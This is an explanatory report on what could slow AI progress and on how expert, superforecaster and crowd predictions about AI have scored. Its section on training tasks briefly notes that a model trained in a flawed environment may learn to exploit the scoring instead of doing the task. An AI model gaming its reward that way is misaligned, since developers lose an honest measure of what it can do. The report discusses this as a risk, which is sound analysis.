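log 24 = log 4 + log 6, or 3.18 = 1.39 + 1.79

If compute stopped growing while methods kept improving, progress would slow but not stall. The yearly gain would fall from 3.18 to 1.79, or 56% of its former level. If growth in time horizons slowed by the same proportion, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to about seven, roughly the pace METR reported for 2019 to early 2025.

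This calculation's weak point is that it treats the two inputs as independent. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. A change that helps a small model may also fail in a large one, so they have to test it again at the larger scale, which takes more compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) also suggests that researchers value compute highly. To keep their coding agents for three months, they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount but only 30% of its compute.

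Suppose that a share s of the growth in efficiency would disappear if compute stopped growing. Efficiency would then grow at (1 − s) × 56%, which is 28% if s is 50%, and 11%, close to a plateau, if s is 80%. Nobody outside the laboratories has a good measurement of s, but it would probably be small at first. Researchers could still run as many experiments as before on the existing chips, so efficiency growth would slow only insofar as each new improvement took more experiments than the last. A halt in compute growth would therefore look like a moderate slowdown for a year or two, and could look like a stall later.

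### Chips and electricity

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). That is 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run agents has grown faster, largely because of newer chips. It rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), but Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

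The 4-fold growth in the worked example is therefore too high for the world's chip supply, though a company can expand its biggest training run at that rate for a while by giving the run a larger share of the company's chips. With 2.5-fold growth, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and better methods account for 66% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that single training runs matter less than outsiders had thought. Kaplan writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and that public estimates have usually been too high. Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more. Running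 at 40% of their maximum speed, 100,000 chips of the kind common in 2024 would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A shortage of chips would probably first limit Anthropic's experiments and its service to customers.

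Chip production depends on a few firms, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced processors. A war or a long factory stoppage could cut supply abruptly. If sales merely stopped growing, though, total computing power would keep rising for years, because each quarter's chips add to those already running. After steady growth of 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the latest quarter provide about a fifth of all the computing power in use. If sales stayed at that level and nobody retired old chips, the total would grow by about 80% in the first year, 45% in the second and 31% in the third.

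Electricity is a separate limit, since a company can own chips that it has no power to run. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Power needs grow more slowly than compute because newer chips do more work per watt. If work per watt improves by 40% a year, an illustrative rate, compute growth of 2.5-fold a year requires about 1.8 times as much power each year. At that pace the largest site would need nearly ten gigawatts by September 2030, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Companies can avoid building such a site by spreading the work over several places, though this makes the work slower and more complex. Delays in connecting data centres to the grid would first make them open late, and would affect the ability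 of new models perhaps a year afterwards.

Epoch AI examined these limits together in *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025). It projected that, if past trends held, the largest models of 2030 would take about a thousand times as much compute as those of 2025, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need gigawatts of power. The compute increase works out to about 4-fold a year, as in the worked example. Epoch judged that growth on this scale could continue until 2030. The projection shows what is physically and financially possible, not what companies will choose to do. Anthropic's progress with comparatively small training runs also suggests that AI may become more capable without the full thousandfold increase.

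### Money

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2025 and expected to spend 77% more in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Computing power sold grew 2.5-fold a year, so each dollar apparently bought about 40% more of it each year. The comparison is rough because the spending also covers land and buildings, but it implies that the computing power sold would still grow about 40% a year if budgets stayed flat. Together with sixfold gains in efficiency, that would sustain about 79% of the current pace of progress.

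A fall in spending would do more damage, and the way companies now finance their data centres makes one easier to imagine. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that share prices depend on AI delivering the profits investors expect. If those profits don't appear, lenders may withdraw from several companies at once.

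Such a crash is the most likely way for several inputs to fail together. It would cut chip orders and the budgets for the researchers and experiments that keep efficiency growing, so the 56% calculation would no longer apply. Capability would not suffer immediately, because the chips already installed would keep working even if lenders forced companies to cancel some of their planned data centres. Companies can cut spending on agents and experiments more easily than they can abandon a half-finished building, so research would probably slow before growth in computing capacity did.

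### Better methods

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates algorithmic progress by placing models on a common scale like the ECI and comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same score. The compute needed fell about sixfold a year, which is faster than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates the gain in algorithmic efficiency at 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that this result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their makers had used a great deal of compute to compensate for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with much less. The 60-fold figure is therefore useful for predicting how soon smaller companies will catch up, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best methods improve.

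| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth | Pace left if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 44% |
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 24-fold | 56% |
| 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 15-fold | 66% |
| 4-fold | 60-fold | 240-fold | 75% |

The last column does not account for how methods depend on experiments. Even so, a twentyfold difference between efficiency estimates moves the answer only from 44% to 75%.

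Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Part of his evidence is a comparison of models' ability with their pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing a working program.

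IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) compares models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of these OpenAI models, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. Most of these gains came after pretraining. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so the figures do not separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

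Another source of progress replaced pretraining when its gains weakened, but pretraining has since become productive again. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the chart as showing that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern may come from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that its test data are limited. If the chart is roughly right, it counts against Ge and colleagues' model, in which gains from base models fade after November 2024.

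Methods would no longer contribute to progress if pretraining loss stopped falling, gains from reinforcement learning shrank, and no third technique appeared. Outsiders would probably notice within a year, because the large laboratories release several models a year. They would have little warning, since laboratories usually keep their next idea secret until it works.

### Data and training tasks

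The standard account of how data limit pretraining comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They describe loss by a formula of this form:

loss = E + a / Nᵅ + b / Dᵝ

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never completely predictable. If developers run out of new text, D stops growing and the last term stops shrinking. They can still reduce the middle term with larger models, but each increase in size achieves less. A shortage of text would therefore cause diminishing returns well before a complete halt. The formula also doesn't account for changes in text quality, which developers can improve by filtering text or having models write new material.

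Developers need verifiable tasks for reinforcement learning. Laboratories treat the supply of these tasks as a trade secret, and there is no public figure for how fast it is growing. AI is not yet much help in producing them. When OpenAI's researchers asked agents to build environments for training and testing models, the agents succeeded 29% of the time, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If an environment contains mistakes, a model may learn to exploit the scoring instead of doing the task, a risk Kaplan also warns about.

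Reinforcement learning also benefited from rapid growth in compute that cannot last. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 5% of a company's training compute in one year and 50% in the next, while the total grows 4-fold. Its compute then grows 40-fold. In the following year its share can at most double, so if the total grows 4-fold again, its compute grows at most 8-fold. After that it can grow no faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. At Anthropic, METR instead found that progress accelerated in 2026. The prediction may still prove right for 2027, but the argument covers only reinforcement learning, and the recovery of pretraining may have made up for any slowdown there.

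### AI's help with AI research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much research its agents can do by themselves. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The results varied greatly with the kind of work:

| Research task | Completed without help |
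|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

From August to October, AI agents completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

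METR's logistic curve gives a rough estimate of the time horizon implied by these numbers. If the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of three and six hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 55 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. That pace is similar to the one on METR's chart, though the horizons are much shorter. On the same curves, the 80% horizon, which requires greater reliability, rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. This agrees with Naam's finding that it grew slowly, although tasks that short lie outside the range of the data.

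These figures show that agents can take over a growing share of well-defined research work, but not how much faster OpenAI develops better models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Research steps also depend on one another, so the steps that agents do badly can hold up the rest. If half of a researcher's time goes into coding and an agent makes that half eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8, times as fast.

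METR considered a similar problem in a July 2026 note on Anthropic, whose code output had risen eightfold. Coding might have become much easier, with most of the extra code worth little, or only somewhat easier, with the extra code worth a lot. If coding had become much easier and the extra code were also worth a lot, researchers would have produced more than eight times as much. Line counts can't show which of the two explanations is right, and neither implies that research is eight times as fast.

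People have still come up with most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One said that an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

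An independent test, reported in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, found a similar weakness. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned the most ambitious within a day, and they finished with over half their budget for model use unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. But the logs record how early the agents gave up on ambitious ideas, so that finding does not depend on the reviewers' judgment.

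The better evidence on acceleration comes from results. iXBT reports that progress at OpenAI since August 2025 has run at 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for frontier models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% faster, and the two periods overlap. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that progress at Anthropic had accelerated to 1.9 times its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and as of October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. The two companies may have accelerated by different amounts, or their indices and periods may be too different to compare.

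Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR found these answers hard to interpret, and they are compatible with a much smaller effect on progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, ten times the gain it then saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues instead that people working 40 times as fast would much more than double the pace. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies that a 12-fold gain makes progress 1.6 times as fast. METR's figure of 1.9 times is somewhat higher, which fits Redwood Research's criticism, though staff probably overestimate their gains and other causes contributed to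 the acceleration.

Losing AI's help would not by itself stall progress. If METR's attribution is right, Anthropic would return to roughly its pace of 2024 and 2025. METR saw no significant bottleneck in methods, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind several times about individual bottlenecks. Because agents already do so much daily work, if they stopped improving, the effect would be visible in the pace of research within months.

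### Slowing down on purpose

Governments or companies could also slow AI even if every input remains plentiful. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

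In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), they include risk assessments, compulsory tests, outside evaluators working within the companies, and two direct limits on speed. First, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Second, an agency could block models above certain capability levels until safety had improved to match. Amodei gives no values for those levels.

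The waiting period would slow progress only moderately. If a new generation takes six months and its developers can do nothing useful until they have the previous model's help, adding 60 to 90 days would reduce the pace to between 67% and 75% of its previous rate. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. The capability limits could stall progress if the agency set them near the current frontier and safety research failed to meet the agency's conditions.

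OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Laboratories would cross a limit only after reaching agreed milestones in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan replied that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3, and would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. He prefers a combination of tests on finished models, outside auditors and a delay before internal use.

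Limits on training compute also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. But if efficiency grows sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 15 months. A fixed cap would therefore slow progress but not stop it, and regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold ability at a fixed level.

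These were still proposals in early December 2026. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei says a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. A ban in one country would stop progress there, but progress worldwide would stall only if competitors elsewhere also stopped.

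Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. If horizons double every four months, a six-week delay leaves them about a fifth lower than they would have been, with no lasting change in their growth rate. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original date or the new one. It also notes that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. During those months, outsiders could see only part of Anthropic's progress. Longer release delays would make public scores level off while the company's internal models kept improving.

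## Expert and crowd forecasts and how they have scored

Combining separate estimates of chips, money and methods into one forecast requires judgment. Researchers therefore ask AI scientists, economists, professional forecasters and the public what they expect, and later compare the answers with events. Most people whose forecasts can now be checked underestimated AI progress, especially in mathematics and programming, while company leaders and a few modellers somewhat overestimated it. Most forecasts about AI on roads and in hospitals cannot be checked yet.

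### How researchers collect and score forecasts

A panel answers questions at regular intervals, so researchers can see when its members change their minds. In a tournament, participants compete to make the most accurate forecasts, often for money. Anyone can enter a forecast on a prediction site such as Metaculus, which combines the entries into one figure. Modelling groups calculate a date from stated assumptions about how AI develops, and adjust them as evidence comes in.

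For events that either happen or don't, the usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

The Brier score for a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Because anyone can be lucky once, researchers average the score over many questions. They also check calibration, which means that about 60% of the events a forecaster rated at 60% should happen. For quantities, such as a test score, researchers ask for a median, the value the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Many also ask for the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the outcome should land between them about half the time.

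Crowds do fairly well by these standards. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasts on about a million resolved questions across four platforms generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Superforecasters, most of whom earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US intelligence research agency's tournament, do better. A 2015 study found that they could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Their record comes from forecasts of geopolitical events months ahead, so it may not carry over to forecasts of a technology over a decade.

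AI systems have nearly caught up with professional forecasters on such questions. The professionals at Metaculus led a team of AI forecasters by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts that includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing.

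In 2025 most of the panel rejected the timelines of AI company leaders, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The experts on the panel also disagreed widely with each other, and these differences accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers, so profession explains little of the disagreement.

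The survey described three scenarios for 2030, in the slowest of which AI plateaus close to its 2025 level, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030. The average answer was 28% for the slowest scenario and 23% for the fastest. Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the chances that the average expert gave each scenario. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has since corrected its wording. An expert who was sure that 28% of the panel would choose the slowest scenario, and that most of the others would choose the middle one, would answer 28% while giving the slowest scenario no chance of winning the vote. The 28% is therefore not comparable with the 5% chance that the appliedAI Institute gives a plateau.

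### The Millennium Prize question

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve another. The median expert forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

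Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains how the question on the Millennium Prize Problems resolves in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A solution counts only if the Clay Institute accepts it, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. If AI only assists, five specialists would have to agree that its contribution was original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

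The waiting period made a "yes" for 2027 almost impossible from the start, because somebody would have had to publish the solution before the end of 2025. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years, and the Clay Institute cannot recognise the solution before late 2028, so the 2027 question should still resolve as "no". An expert who gave 10% will then get a Brier score of 0.01, which is excellent. If the question had required only a published solution, the same forecast would have scored 0.81. The 2030 question could still go either way, because the Clay Institute took seven years after publication to recognise the solution to the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of its prize problems solved earlier.

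Other groups' forecasts of the event itself were no better. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median was December 2035. To count for that question, the AI must work independently and the solution must appear in a peer-reviewed publication, but there is no two-year wait. Only 17 people had answered, too few for much of a crowd forecast.

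### Why fast and slow forecasters disagreed

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". According to LEAP, forecasters who gave high estimates treated this as strong evidence. They also pointed to gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and argued that mathematics suits AI because it has a clear structure and checkable answers. Most thought somewhat better language models would be enough, especially with proof checkers and human partners.

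Forecasters with low estimates replied that gifted pupils can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They thought existing AI could recombine methods but not invent the concepts a solution would need. One also doubted that training could make a system better than its teachers, because reinforcement learning needs problems whose solutions developers can reward. The Clay Institute's president said in June 2025 that the world was "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium problems.

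The forecasters who gave low probabilities were right about the prize's paperwork but underestimated how soon AI would solve the problem. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, since the solution came after 20 months, though from OpenAI. Mayland had considered whether Hassabis was serious or merely selling something, and then gave his statement more weight than anything else. Mayland's 40% for 2030 was about twice the median. He had expected other panellists to give the statement more weight, but notes that they did not all have the same information and that the prize's fine print may have lowered their forecasts. In this case, a company leader with inside knowledge was a better guide than the slow rate at which people had solved such problems in the past.

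### The panel's forecasts of spring 2026

LEAP asked about time horizons and general AI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. Experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

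The median expert expected a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. The experts' forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, in line with METR's older trend, but their forecast of growth from 3.4 to eight hours by 2030 implies one of about three years. The two medians may come from different people, but together they imply that the trend continues until December 2026 and then slows abruptly. If the horizon instead keeps doubling every four to seven months from Mythos Preview's level, it will pass eight hours between autumn 2026 and early 2027.

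The panel defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

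The 2050 date doesn't account for the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. A forecaster who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 50% by the late 2050s.

The panel raised its expectations modestly during the preceding nine months. Members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

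In its next two waves, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the consequences of AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the questions on catastrophes, cybercrime and limits on model releases. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers what rapid progress could bring, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

### The record since 2022

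The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress, including scores on the mathematics test MATH and the general knowledge test MMLU.

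A different crowd's forecasts for 2025 scored better. Epoch AI scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress. The baselines for the coding and mathematics tests below include OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year.

| Question | Baseline | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
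|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (use of a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
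| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Among the tests, the forecasts were far off only for Cybench. Some forecasters had not extended its past trend, and many had expected companies to withhold high scores that would reveal an ability to carry out cyberattacks. The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and two errors contributed about equally. The survey gave an out-of-date starting figure (the true one was about $6.4 billion), and revenue then grew 4.8-fold, while the median answer implied 3.4-fold growth.

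These forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals and followers of the AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their success therefore does not show that experts in general forecast AI progress well. It also does not support the early dates, because those who expected such machines after 2030 predicted the 2025 results about equally well. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree on next year's scores but disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, if one of them thinks the scores mean little.

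LEAP's experts forecast similar tests less accurately, partly because they were forecasting further ahead. In late 2025 their median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This apparent five years of progress came from only a few problems. A reader noted below the article that the set contained 15, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them.

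The FrontierMath result is harder to explain away. The median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, but AI reached 94% in September 2026. Even Todd, a panel member who has long argued that AGI may come soon, had forecast only 32% for the end of 2026. Todd gives two reasons for the error. The first is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd set many forecasts midway between the faster and slower trends. The second is that Todd read low scores on the wrong scale. When ability improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 2% may be only a few steps from solving most of the test.

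Todd's overall scoring, from October 2026, covers 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. This is strong evidence against forecasts of a stall by 2026, but the misses are not all independent. Progress in mathematics, programming and software tasks sped up together, so a forecaster who missed the common cause would miss on all three. Test scores are also available within months, while slower outcomes can't yet be used to judge any of the forecasts.

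A more varied set of forecasts looks better calibrated. On 13 August, a forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored ten predictions for 2026. The forecaster had given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of managing each of five harder versions. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph request. A mathematics paper fit for a top journal was borderline, because AI had proved new results but might not explain them well enough.

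If those probabilities were right, about five predictions should come true by December, and about three by mid-August if successes arrive evenly. Three or four had come true by mid-August, but the forecaster judges that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, mainly because mathematics was so far ahead. Video and logistics were roughly on schedule. In logistics, nobody had shown an AI organising a child's birthday party or a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish.

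### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. The AI Futures Project, which created it, estimated in August 2026 that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, a step that the scenario places 18 months after its start would take 24 months. The project also acknowledged that China had not merged its AI companies' work into a national effort, which the scenario predicted by mid-2026, and that results from the survey it uses to track public concern had not changed.

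The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd also notes that the scenario showed the course its writers thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. Some lag behind the scenario was therefore likely, and 75% is a very good result for one that many readers took as extreme. But the project chose the measures itself, and the figure depends on how it averages them.

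In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and carry out tasks lasting weeks on its own. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. It proposed calling the forecast wrong if, by July 2027, AI clearly could not automate AI research or other remote work on a similar scale.

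The article worked backwards from March 2027 so that the forecast could be tested sooner. On that timetable, agents in September 2026 would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI is a different company and research tasks are broader than engineering, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap. Anthropic still has until mid-2027 but will probably miss that deadline.

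The same article's sceptical forecast was also wrong. It extended METR's trend to predict that AI would complete 16-hour tasks with 50% success and three-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached both levels in spring. METR's older trend therefore underestimated near-term progress, while Anthropic's timetable greatly overestimated it.

Dario Amodei had also expected AI to write 90% of code between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this had not happened by about November, though AI's share of code at Anthropic was near 90% by early 2026. That delay fits Todd's rule of thumb that whatever company leaders promise within six months will take six to 18 months. The rule suits narrow, near-term promises but has not yet been tested on claims about AI that can do everything.

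### Where modellers and sceptics stand now

The AI Futures Project focuses on when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update brought the dates forward only slightly. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

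The group now relies mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version of its model, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the waiting time is:

months = T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and T is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimates that u = 2, U = 20 and T = 5. The fraction is then 19, which is about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028.

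The date depends on inputs that are much less certain than the arithmetic. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was an underestimate because enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029.

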